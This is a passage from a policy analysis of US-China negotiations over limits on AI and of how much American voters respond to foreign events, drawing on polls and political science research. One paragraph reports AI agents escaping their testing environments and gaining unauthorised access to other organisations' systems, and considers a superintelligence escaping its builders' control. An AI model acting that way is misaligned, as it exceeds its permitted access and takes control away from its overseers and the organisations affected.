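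On the other hand, a pause in training would leave existing American models on sale, and Chinese developers could go on learning from them. They have also begun to train on domestic chips, and they don't need American products to attract customers. American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year before the Brussels Times article appeared. Chinese models are far cheaper, and American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, so this fall is weaker evidence of Chinese ability than it looks. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies would keep developing AI without new American models to follow, though more slowly at first.

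How much the United States would give up by pausing depends on the size of its lead, and estimates differ widely. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months, while Trump told reporters in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the United States could pause for longer than MIRI believes without losing its lead.

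Opponents of moving first reply that a pause would use up the lead that makes bargaining and caution possible. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A country that is ahead can also take a few months to test a dangerous model without being overtaken. In Gan's model, some American speed limits would lower the risk from American AI but raise the total risk, because a racing follower could catch up just as both countries reached highly capable systems.

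Bessent's claim is plausible for modest agreements, such as a warning channel. But a larger American lead may make China less willing to accept a halt, because a halt would preserve whatever gap existed when it began. Chinese leaders already see talk of new safety rules as an attempt to slow their country down and create an American monopoly, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*.

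Past cases suggest that a rival is more likely to match American restraint when that restraint is conditional. Nixon renounced biological weapons unconditionally, and the Soviet Union did not follow. Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing depended on other states' restraint, which was easy to check because every test left fallout. The United States could make a similar offer on AI, with a date for resuming development if China had not joined. That would risk only part of the American lead, but Washington would need a way to detect Chinese training runs, which are harder to detect than atmospheric tests.

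### What Beijing has refused

China has rejected a slowdown proposed by Amodei, not by the American government. The Brussels Times reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed his appeal as fearmongering and that the state newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Amodei had said openly that he wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to equal limits, especially if Washington offered to relax its chip controls in return, which Trump has not done.

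There are still good reasons to expect China to refuse. The Brussels Times article argues that China is catching up with the United States in models and adding electricity generation much faster, so a ceiling would come just as its advantages were growing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week, says Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies are short of compute and think self-improving AI is a long way off. Chan thinks the leadership worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party.

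If Chan is right, fear of superintelligence would not be enough to make China observe a halt, so inspections and penalties would be needed. American conduct suggests that much the same is true of the United States.

China favours international institutions for AI. At the 2025 APEC summit, President Xi Jinping promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which he said could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The organization was founded on 29 July 2026. This shows that China was willing to lead an institution without the United States, but founding one does not commit China to slowing its own AI development.

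### Leadership as staying ahead

In the argument about preconditions, American leadership means initiating an agreement. Trump, his science adviser Michael Kratsios and the policy analysts McBride and Thierer use "leadership" to mean having the best AI, and they hold that safety comes from staying ahead, not from treaties. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain", according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

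There is a serious argument for keeping the American lead in AI. Bessent says American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country with the best model for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before others learn to attack them. This protection does not depend on Chinese honesty, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention left its members relying on a Soviet promise that nobody could verify.

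A lead over China helps against hostile Chinese AI but does little to prevent accidents with a country's own systems. According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in the months before the September summit. All four developers are American or American-owned, and being ahead of China did not prevent any of these incidents. If a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, building it first would not protect a country.

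A lead also allows time for caution only if the leading country is willing to give up some of its lead. Amodei would slow down while keeping China behind. Trump said in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". As long as that remains the policy, the lead may deter China, but it gives American developers no extra time to make their systems safe.

People who equate leadership with staying ahead can accept that a halt would require US participation. They object to the halt itself, so arguments about who should start the negotiations are unlikely to persuade them.

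### The talks of 2026

The United States opposes international control of AI, as Trump and Kratsios said at the UN in September, but it does hold talks on narrower risks. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary and concerns American companies, so it places no obligations on China.

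In May, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. At the Washington summit in September, the two countries agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, though Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump made clear that he did not want to share much: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

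In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected it to include an exchange of best practices on testing and human control of AI. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

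Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury was negotiating with China over AI risks while helping to limit the compute China could use. The two policies are compatible in Gan's terms, because a follower with less compute takes longer to catch up. Chinese officials deciding whether to trust American inspectors may find them less compatible.

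Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The incident channel made no visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" it, which is weaker than what the White House announced in September.

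The most specific result was the unwritten understanding about keeping humans involved in major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. For example, a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not have time to evaluate it.

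Trump's remarks that week seemed to conflict. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, yet at the APEC summit he opposed any "globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which would be consistent with the Accord but would leave little for a treaty to cover.

The table sets the year's results against the four aims of AI governance.

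| Aim | Position at the end of November 2026 | American action so far |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The governments have agreed on a channel but have not said what they would report | Leadership, since Washington proposed the channel |
| Shared safety tests | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | Willingness to participate, but no common tests yet |
| Market rules | No joint rules, and a voluntary accord for American companies | Opposition to international regulation |
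| A halt | Trump rejects a slowdown and Xi has not agreed to one | Opposition |

The military understanding fits none of the four aims because it restricts how armed forces use AI, not what companies build or sell.

The rows are also roughly ordered by how much each aim would demand of the two rivals. The Indian Express article rates incident communication as the most feasible area for cooperation, because neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. It also suggests that common testing methods could help the two governments agree on a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities. Such tests would also help with a halt, since governments cannot stop development at a given level until they can recognise it. But the tests would be just as useful to two countries that intended to keep racing, so progress on testing would not by itself show that either was ready to stop.

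Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Their trade truce runs out on 10 January and the dispute over chips is unresolved, so AI safety will compete with both for their attention. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether earlier agreements were put into practice. Officials would have to decide what counts as an incident before the incident channel could operate.

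## How much American voters attend to foreign policy

A foreign embargo or a Chinese breakthrough could influence officials in Washington directly, but events abroad create pressure from voters only if voters notice them. ControlAI's critic thought voters would not, "except for war". If the critic is right, a British ban on superintelligence would win no votes for an American politician who proposed the same ban. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are a partial test of this claim, because Americans voted eight months into a war with Iran.

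Attention to foreign policy can mean following foreign news, knowing facts about other countries, holding stable opinions, or voting based on those opinions. A voter may do one of these without the others. For example, a voter may hold the same view of China for twenty years without ever reading about it, or read about China every day but choose a candidate based on abortion policy.

### Following, knowing, judging and voting

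The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who say they follow the news all or most of the time fell from 51% in 2016 to 38% in 2022. Those figures cover news of every kind, so the share who follow foreign news that closely is presumably lower. People also exaggerate their news habits in surveys. The political scientist Markus Prior found in 2009 that Americans reported watching roughly three times as much television news as Nielsen's audience records showed.

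The average American correctly answered 6.3 of 12 questions about international affairs in a 2022 Pew survey. *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006), a review of over 50 years of research, reports that almost a quarter of Americans at the height of the Korean War did not know whether China had a Communist government. Many Americans also know little about domestic politics. In 1978, 37% of people in contested congressional districts did not recognise the name of the candidate challenging their representative, even when an interviewer read it out.

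Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro tested whether public opinion on foreign policy is stable by comparing answers to 425 questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and 1982. Answers to 51% of the questions stayed within six percentage points. When opinion moved, it was usually in response to events, and changes in policy regularly followed. Individuals can change their minds in opposite directions without moving the average, so this is better evidence about the public as a whole than about any one voter.

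Voting is the hardest of the four to measure. Pollsters can ask voters which issues influenced them, but people do not always know their own reasons. Researchers can also compare voters' opinions on an issue with their choice of candidate, while allowing for party loyalty and views on other issues. That comparison can mislead, because people who already like a candidate may adopt the candidate's opinions.

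The four measures can give very different impressions of the same issue. Before the attacks of September 2001, voters had an opinion about terrorism, but few of them were thinking about it. In May 2001, 64% of Americans called international terrorism a major threat to the country, and only 41% in another poll thought President Bush was doing enough to prevent it. Yet terrorism had hardly featured in the election six months before. Aldrich and colleagues show that several major pollsters had asked about terrorism before the attacks, although the commission that investigated the attacks wrote that none had thought the subject was enough on people's minds to ask about.

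### Why polls of the same voters disagree

Pollsters commonly measure salience in three ways. In an open question, such as Gallup's "most important problem", people name an issue in their own words. In a forced choice, they pick one from a list. In a rating question, they consider each issue separately and say how important it is, or whether it was a factor in their vote.

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller offered an explanation for why the question format matters so much. People hold many loosely connected considerations about politics, and when an interviewer asks a question, they answer from whichever come to mind rather than reviewing them all. Answers to an open question therefore reflect what people were already thinking about. A list reminds people of issues they would not have mentioned, and a rating question draws their attention to one issue and encourages them to say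 that it matters.

Pew showed the effect after the 2008 election by asking two groups of voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. In the group that heard no list, 43% named something other than the five issues, compared with 8% of the group that heard it.

Polls also differed widely on how much the Iran war mattered to voters in 2026. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports an open-ended Pew question in which at most 9% of voters can have named the war, because government ethics ranked second to the economy with 9%. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports Gallup ratings in which 77% called the war extremely or very important to their vote. The AP-NORC and Fox News figures that Malley compares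 in *Voters More Worried About Iran War Than Immigration Or Crime* (2026) fall in between, as do those from the NBC News exit poll reported in The Blaze's *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout* (2026).

| What the pollster asked | Pollster | Result for the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Name the issue that matters most, without a list | Pew | At most 9% |
| Was it a crucial factor in your vote? | NBC | 34% |
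| Is it extremely important to your vote? | Gallup | 47% |
| Is it one of the most important issues? | AP-NORC | 62% |
| Was it a crucial or major factor? | NBC | 74% |
| Are you extremely or very concerned about it? | Fox | 75% |
| Is it extremely or very important to your vote? | Gallup | 77% |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest. Ratings run high because voters don't have to choose between issues. In the Gallup poll, the share calling an issue extremely important was 50% each for the economy and health care, 47% for Iran, about 40% for immigration and 29% for climate change, which came last of 11 issues. Those five shares alone add up to about 216%. Fox's question is an even weaker guide to how people vote, since a person can worry about a war without voting on it.

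Commentators could therefore choose the number that suited their argument. *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?* (Vespa, 2026) concluded that it was not, because the cost of living led voters' concerns. Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms* used the 74% figure to argue that foreign policy had played a serious role. Both claims can be true, because a war can rank below prices and still matter to most voters.

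Another weakness of exit polls is that voters answer after making their choice. Traditionally, interviewers give a questionnaire to voters at regular intervals as they leave a sample of polling places. Because so many Americans now vote early or by post, pollsters also interview people by other means. The AP Voter Poll of 2026, which the research company SSRS ran for the Associated Press and other news organisations, combined about 75,000 interviews before election day with some 25,000 at polling places in 15 states, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026). The poll also found that about a third of voters called the war crucial, but this probably does not independently confirm NBC's 34%, since the news organisations appear to have drawn on the same interviews.

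### From an ignorant public to a conditional one

The critic's view was once standard among scholars. In 1950 Gabriel Almond noticed that Americans named international issues in Gallup's open question only after a war or crisis had begun. He concluded that their views on foreign policy were passing moods without much content. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought the public was harmful as well as ignorant, because it had pushed governments to be too pacifist in peacetime and too warlike in war. Later writers called this the Almond-Lippmann consensus.

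Public opposition to the Vietnam War weakened that consensus, and so did better surveys. From 1968 the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asked people to place themselves and the candidates on a seven-point scale. Suppose a voter stands at *x* on the scale, candidates A and B stand at *a* and *b*, and the voter gives the issue a weight of *w*. The issue then pulls the voter towards A by

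*w*(|*x* − *b*| − |*x* − *a*|)

If the voter is at 2, A at 3 and B at 6, the pull is 3*w*. If B moves to 3 as well, the pull is zero, however much the voter cares about the issue.

In 1968 Americans cared about the Vietnam War but had no clear way to vote on it. Richard Nixon said he had a plan to end the war and Hubert Humphrey would have continued President Johnson's policies, but voters could hardly tell their positions apart. Many assumed that the candidate they already preferred agreed with them. Four years later George McGovern promised to bring the troops home within six months. Voters saw the difference between him and Nixon, and Vietnam influenced their choices more than any other issue.

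John Aldrich, John Sullivan and Eugene Borgida turned this into a general account in 1989. For foreign policy to affect an election, they argued, voters must have opinions about it, those opinions must come to mind during the campaign, and the candidates must visibly differ. They tested this with the academic surveys of 1980 and 1984 and a national survey that Gallup conducted for them. Large majorities could describe both their own positions and the candidates', and they saw bigger differences between the candidates on foreign and defence issues than on domestic ones. Foreign policy affected their votes at least as much as domestic issues did.

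Ronald Reagan ran in both of those elections, at a tense point in the Cold War, so the result may not apply to quieter times. Critics also pointed out that the academic surveys had asked only about foreign issues that were already prominent, such as defence spending and the Soviet Union. When Sowmya Anand and Jon Krosnick asked about a wider range of issues in the 2000 election, they found that opinions on a foreign policy goal affected how people judged the candidates. They looked for the effect in each issue's "issue public", the minority of citizens who follow that issue closely and may vote on it.

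Research on the 2004 election found a similar pattern for the war in Iraq. About a third of voters said a foreign policy issue was the most important factor in their choice. Among these voters, opinions about the Iraq war affected the vote more than opinions about which candidate would handle the economy better. Among voters who cared most about economic or social issues, views of the war made little difference. Aldrich and colleagues, who reviewed this work two years later, concluded that foreign policy can substantially affect elections but that the effect is "highly contingent".

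Trade is a harder case for that view. In 2009, Alexandra Guisinger studied whether voters hold politicians to account for their votes on trade, using a large survey of the 2006 midterms that included questions about a free-trade agreement with Central America. Trade ranked low among voters' concerns, and many did not know how their own members of Congress had voted on the agreement, so politicians had little reason to fear punishment for a vote on trade. Voters did not use their opinions on trade to judge their representatives, though they did have them, and skilled workers tended to favour free trade more than unskilled workers did, as economic theory predicts.

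Two later works differ on how much issues influence votes. For a 2012 book, Gabriel Lenz followed the same people through election campaigns and found that many had chosen a politician first and then adopted the politician's policies. That would mean some of the earlier evidence for voting on foreign policy is weaker than it looked. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing candidates and giving them random positions. In both the United States and Israel, positions on security policy affected people's choices about as much as positions on economic policy. But they told participants where the candidates stood, whereas in a real campaign a candidate has to get voters to notice a foreign policy position before it can win or lose votes.

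### Foreign issues in exit polls since 2004

In most recent elections, the television networks' exit polls have asked voters to choose the most important issue from a short list.

| Election | Foreign issues on the list | Immigration | Most popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Terrorism 19%, Iraq 15% | Not offered | Moral values 22% |
| 2008 | Iraq 10%, terrorism 9% | Not offered | Economy 63% |
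| 2010 | Afghanistan 7% | 8% | Economy 63% |
| 2012 | Foreign policy 5% | Not offered | Economy 59% |
| 2014 | Foreign policy 13% | 14% | Economy 45% |
| 2016 | Terrorism 18%, foreign policy 13% | 13% | Economy 52% |
| 2018 | None | 23% | Health care 41% |
| 2020 | None | Not offered | Economy 35% |
| 2022 | None | 10% | Inflation 31% |
| 2024 | Foreign policy 4% | 11% | Democracy 34% |

About a third of voters chose a foreign issue in 2004 and 2016, when terrorism was on the list, but only 4% did in 2024, despite the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. These shares depend a good deal on which issues the poll lists. For example, voters who cared most about Ukraine in 2022 had no option to say so. The table omits the 2006 midterms because that year's poll asked voters to rate each issue separately. More than a third rated Iraq extremely important, which is not comparable with the 15% who chose it from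 a list in 2004.

The 2010 figure weakens the critic's exception for war. Only 7% of voters chose the war in Afghanistan as their top issue, though about 100,000 American troops were there at the time. In early 2007, over a third of Americans named Iraq in response to Gallup's open question. Voters pay much more attention to some wars than others, and they can stop paying attention to a long war while it is still going on if it has few visible consequences at home.

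In 2026 most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Less than half chose anything else, including a war that was still unresolved.

### The Iran war and the vote

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, then closed to normal shipping, and fuel prices rose. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that by October about seven in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make ending the war a top priority, and about eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living. Republicans lost both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections.

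Views of the war closely matched the vote. Of the 63% of voters in the NBC exit poll who thought military action had been the wrong decision, 82% voted Democratic, according to *Exit Poll* (Thies, 2026). Of the 37% who thought it was right, 91% voted Republican. About 85% of voters therefore either opposed the war and voted Democratic or supported it and voted Republican.

Party loyalty matched the vote even more closely. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows that 97% of voters who identified with or leaned towards the Democrats voted for a Democrat, and 92% of their Republican counterparts voted for a Republican. Many Democrats would have opposed any war that Trump started, and would have voted against his party even without one. Some of the voters who called the war a crucial factor would therefore probably have made the same choice without it.

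Republicans who opposed the war are more informative, because their opinion conflicted with their party's. About a quarter of Republicans told the CBS exit poll that the war was a mistake, as Outlook India reports, but only 6% of Republicans in the ABC figures voted Democratic. Even if all of those defectors opposed the war, about three-quarters of the Republicans who opposed it did not vote Democratic. Defections also rose little overall. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) puts them at an estimated 6% of Republican voters, compared with 5% in 2024.

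The war could have done more damage by keeping Republicans at home. Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) found in early October that 46% of people who backed Republican candidates were extremely motivated to vote, down from 58% at the same point in 2022. Among those backing Democrats, the figure rose from 56% to 63%. High prices and Trump's general unpopularity could explain these changes just as well as the war, and the president's party usually does badly in midterms.

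It is also hard to separate the war from the cost of living. A voter who said prices mattered most may have been thinking of the petrol that the war made more expensive, so the forced choice may understate the war's effect. Voters who worried about affording petrol were more likely to oppose the war. The critic could reply that these voters noticed the price of petrol, and would have been just as angry if a refinery fire had raised it.

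The Iran war may also have hurt Republicans by making their priorities seem different from voters' own. The organisation More in Common found that Democrats and independents saw immigration and the war as the Republican Party's top priorities, while most voters considered the cost of living more important. A foreign policy can lose a party votes this way even if few people name it as their main concern.

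A better test would compare places instead of asking people for their reasons. David Karol and Edward Miguel did this for the 2004 election, using the number of soldiers from each area who had been killed or wounded in Iraq. They found that casualties reduced Bush's vote outside the South but not within it. A similar study of 2026 could use local fuel and fertiliser costs. Truthdig notes that farming states such as Iowa and Kansas moved from Republican to Democratic, as one would expect if those costs mattered, but this is weak evidence because so much of the country moved the same way.

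Politicians believed the war with Iran was costing them votes. Republican candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa called for it to end quickly. Malley reports that Ken Paxton, who lost the Senate race in Texas, said privately that the war and its effect on petrol prices had caused most of his campaign's problems. After the election even Trump accepted that "part of it was Iran".

### What voters notice besides war

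Few Americans think about foreign policy unprompted, and fewer still treat it as the most important issue when they vote. Still, several foreign issues besides war have influenced American votes.

People can react to the effects of trade policy when they vote, even if they know nothing about the policy itself or, like the voters Guisinger studied, don't know how their representatives voted on it. David Autor and colleagues found that areas which lost more jobs to Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. Before the 2018 midterms, China and other countries responded to Trump's tariffs with their own, many of them on farm products. Emily Blanchard, Chad Bown and Davin Chor found that Republican House candidates lost support in the counties that these retaliatory tariffs hit hardest.

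The 2018 result is evidence against step 3 of the argument, that foreign events short of war create little domestic pressure, because members of the president's party lost votes after foreign governments took a peaceful action. The embargo that Amadori and his co-authors propose would create pressure in the same way, although voters might blame the countries imposing it and rally behind their president. A foreign law that cost Americans nothing would not create pressure this way.

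Immigration is partly a foreign issue, since it depends on conditions in other countries and on agreements with Mexico and others. In February 2024, 28% of Americans named it in Gallup's open question, more than any other issue. That November, 11% of voters chose it as their top issue in the network exit poll, and 20% did in an Associated Press survey. The Associated Press list did not include the state of democracy, the most popular answer in the exit poll. Most voters probably think of immigration as a domestic matter, so the critic could fairly exclude it. But this means a foreign development can matter to voters once they see it as a domestic one.

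Terrorism is closer to war in how much attention voters pay to it, though a single attack can be enough to get their attention. In October 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. The September 11 attacks mostly changed how much people thought about terrorism, and had much less effect on their confidence in the government's ability to protect them. Before 2001, about 12% had a great deal of confidence in it. That share rose to 35% just after the attacks and soon fell back to between 10% and 15%.

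Small groups with ties abroad also pay close attention to particular countries. In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes belonging to a Cuban-American group. Within three weeks President Clinton signed a law he had resisted, which tightened the embargo on Cuba. Cuban Americans were less than 1% of the population, but many lived in Florida, and Clinton was running for re-election. Outrage at the killings explains part of his decision, and it is hard to know how much the election contributed.

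Dearborn, Michigan, which has a large Arab-American population, turned away from the Democrats over the war in Gaza, though American troops were not fighting in it. Joe Biden won nearly 70% of the city's vote in 2020. In 2024, after a year of American support for Israel in the war, Kamala Harris won 36% and Donald Trump 42%. Dearborn has too few voters to have decided Michigan, which Trump carried by about 80,000 votes. National polls, in which 4% of voters chose foreign policy as their top issue, would not have shown a change this large in one city.

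### Freedom to act while voters look elsewhere

Low salience lets a president or senator support an unfamiliar agreement without much risk of losing votes, though it is usually seen as bad for anyone who wants the government to act. The political scientist James Rosenau compared the public to a slumbering giant. Leaders can do largely as they like in foreign policy while it sleeps, but they face a backlash if they go too far and wake it.

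In September 2022, for example, the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Chemical and air-conditioning companies supported the amendment, some Republicans voted for it, and few voters noticed. Politicians have the same freedom to leave agreements. Trump announced in 2017 that he would take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, although polls found that most Americans wanted to stay in. Few of them cared enough to make the decision politically dangerous.

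Leaders may also misjudge what would rouse the public on foreign policy. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in 1993, politicians concluded that the public would not tolerate even a few casualties in such missions, and this belief influenced decisions on Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo. Later research found that support for the Somalia mission had begun to fall when its purpose changed, and that divisions among politicians had reduced it more than the casualties had. When Steven Kull and I. M. Destler asked policymakers how they knew what the public wanted, many members of Congress said they distrusted polls and relied on the media and on constituents who contacted them, while administration officials said they relied on Congress.

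Second-term presidents, who cannot run again, are unlikely to consider public opinion in foreign policy decisions because they have little to gain from it, according to research by Douglas Foyle that Aldrich and colleagues describe. The Iran war fits this finding well. Four Republican senators voted with Democrats in September to limit the war, and candidates in close races distanced themselves from it, but Trump told the Wall Street Journal on election day that he "would have done it again".

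Trump started the war without popular demand for it and continued it when most voters thought it was a mistake. This counts against step 2 of the argument, that the government acts only under domestic pressure. A president could negotiate limits on AI just as independently of voters. But if voters were not paying attention, the president and Congress would hear mainly from those who were, including the companies that the limits would restrict.

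## Whether foreign examples change American opinion

Amadori of ControlAI thinks another country could build popular support in the United States for limits on AI by adopting them first. ControlAI's critic thinks Americans would never notice. Both could be right, because a foreign ban might persuade Americans if they knew about it, but they might never hear of it.

Hearing about something is exposure, and changing one's mind because of it is persuasion. If a share *h* of the public hears about a foreign ban, and a share *m* of those people change their minds, the share of the whole public that changes its mind is

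*h* × *m*

Suppose *m* is 20% (an invented figure). If every American heard about a British ban on superintelligence, 20% of the public would switch to supporting an American one. If only 5% heard about it, 1% of the public would switch. Experiments usually measure only *m*, because researchers give the information to everyone whose reaction they want to test.

### How much Americans hear about AI abroad

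In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Only 18% of men and 7% of women named the United States, while 31% of men and 41% of women named China. About half named neither. Scher and Trump both think the United States is ahead, though they disagree about how far, so most Americans either have the wrong impression of who leads or have none.

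Some of them may have got that impression from real news. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Americans can therefore notice a foreign AI event that has nothing to do with war. But DeepSeek had a product that anyone could try, and it hurt people's investments, while a vote in a foreign parliament does neither. Trump also drew a lesson opposite to ControlAI's, calling DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies to compete harder.

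### When researchers supply the information

Some people change their minds when they learn what other countries have done. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, ran an experiment on family policy, which includes maternity leave and childcare. She told some Americans that the United Nations recommended a policy or that other countries had chosen it, and their support rose substantially. Linos argues that voters find it hard to tell whether a new proposal is sensible or extreme, and that its adoption elsewhere reassures them.

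She also found that voters get little news from abroad, and that most of it is about large or nearby countries. Governments in developed countries were especially likely to copy the countries whose news their citizens followed. Her 2013 book, *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion*, extends the argument to health and employment law. If the same is true of AI, a Canadian or British ban would be more likely to influence Americans than a Norwegian one.

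In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) asked 708 American adults, recruited online, what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. Each person considered five situations, from a large increase abroad to a large cut. The researchers scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same, and it did not fall when they increased it. It was 64 when they made small cuts and over 70 when they made large ones.

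A small American cut scored 50 and a large one 100, so the rise from 53 to 64 is about a fifth of the difference between the two. Most people did not react at all:

| How people responded to other countries | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gave the same answer | 55% | 56% | 55% | 53% |
| Consistently followed other countries | 23% | 21% | 21% | 28% |
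| Consistently did the opposite | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Showed no consistent pattern | 17% | 17% | 19% | 14% |

Republicans were, if anything, slightly more willing than Democrats to follow other countries, but the sample included only 176 Republicans. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because each person saw all five situations, which made the comparison obvious and may have encouraged them to vary their answers. In national surveys that Tingley and Tomz compiled, about 80% of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut its emissions whatever other countries did.

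Many Americans have a similar attitude to AI. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. These voters already want limits regardless of what other countries do, so a foreign example could persuade only the rest, and perhaps not many of them.

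The result for countries that burned more fuel is harder to apply to AI, because many politicians believe that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive military advantage, which no country can gain by emitting more carbon dioxide. If the result did apply, it would suggest that news of a Chinese race towards superintelligence should not weaken American support for restraint.

The kind of promise a foreign government makes also seems to matter. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, in which pledges increased support for ambitious policies in other countries only when they were unconditional. The treaty that Amadori and his co-authors propose is conditional at first, because its duties begin only once enough countries have signed. A single country that banned superintelligence outright might therefore impress Americans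 more than several that had signed the treaty and were waiting for others. A conditional offer may still work better with a rival government, as Kennedy's pause in nuclear testing suggests.

A treaty can also make Americans more willing to punish another country for breaking a promise. In a second experiment, Tingley and Tomz described a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used much more, and 37% of participants wanted to cut off trade with it. When the country had made the promise in a treaty, 51% did. If China signed a treaty on a halt, Americans might similarly become more willing to punish it for cheating, whether or not they became more willing to stop their own companies.

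### Foreign critics of the Iraq war

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the months before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. The National Interest's *Foreign Influence in the News?* explains that most Democratic voters opposed the war even though Democratic leaders in Congress said little against it. This was puzzling because people usually follow their own party's leaders on foreign questions they know little about.

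Hayes and Guardino (2011), in *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion*, proposed that these voters had followed foreign leaders instead. They analysed who appeared in the news and what position each person took, then compared the coverage with polls of Americans from the same months. They used more than 1,400 news stories and nine surveys with over 5,700 respondents, according to Ithaca College's *Matt Guardino, Lecturer in the Department of Politics, Publishes Article*. Hayes and Guardino concluded that foreign opposition had led many Democrats and independents to oppose the war, especially those who followed politics closely.

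*Influence from Abroad* (Hayes and Guardino, 2013) covers exposure as well as persuasion, unlike the experiments. It reports that millions of Americans encountered British, French and United Nations critics of the invasion of Iraq in American media. But the study did not randomly assign people to watch those reports. Some Democrats may have opposed the war because they distrusted President Bush, and then remembered the foreign critics who agreed with them.

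The case also fits the critic's exception for war. American networks reported what the French government thought because American troops were about to invade a country and the US government wanted the Security Council's support. A French law on AI would not get that much coverage. Even with the coverage they received, the foreign critics did not prevent the invasion, which most Americans supported once it began.

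Foreign approval can also increase support for a war. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combined survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. People treated an international institution's endorsement as a second opinion on the president's judgement, so it mattered most to those who lacked confidence in the president or who valued the institution. A UN endorsement of an AI halt would therefore tend to persuade people who distrust Trump. It would probably persuade fewer of his supporters, because Trump rejects international control of AI.

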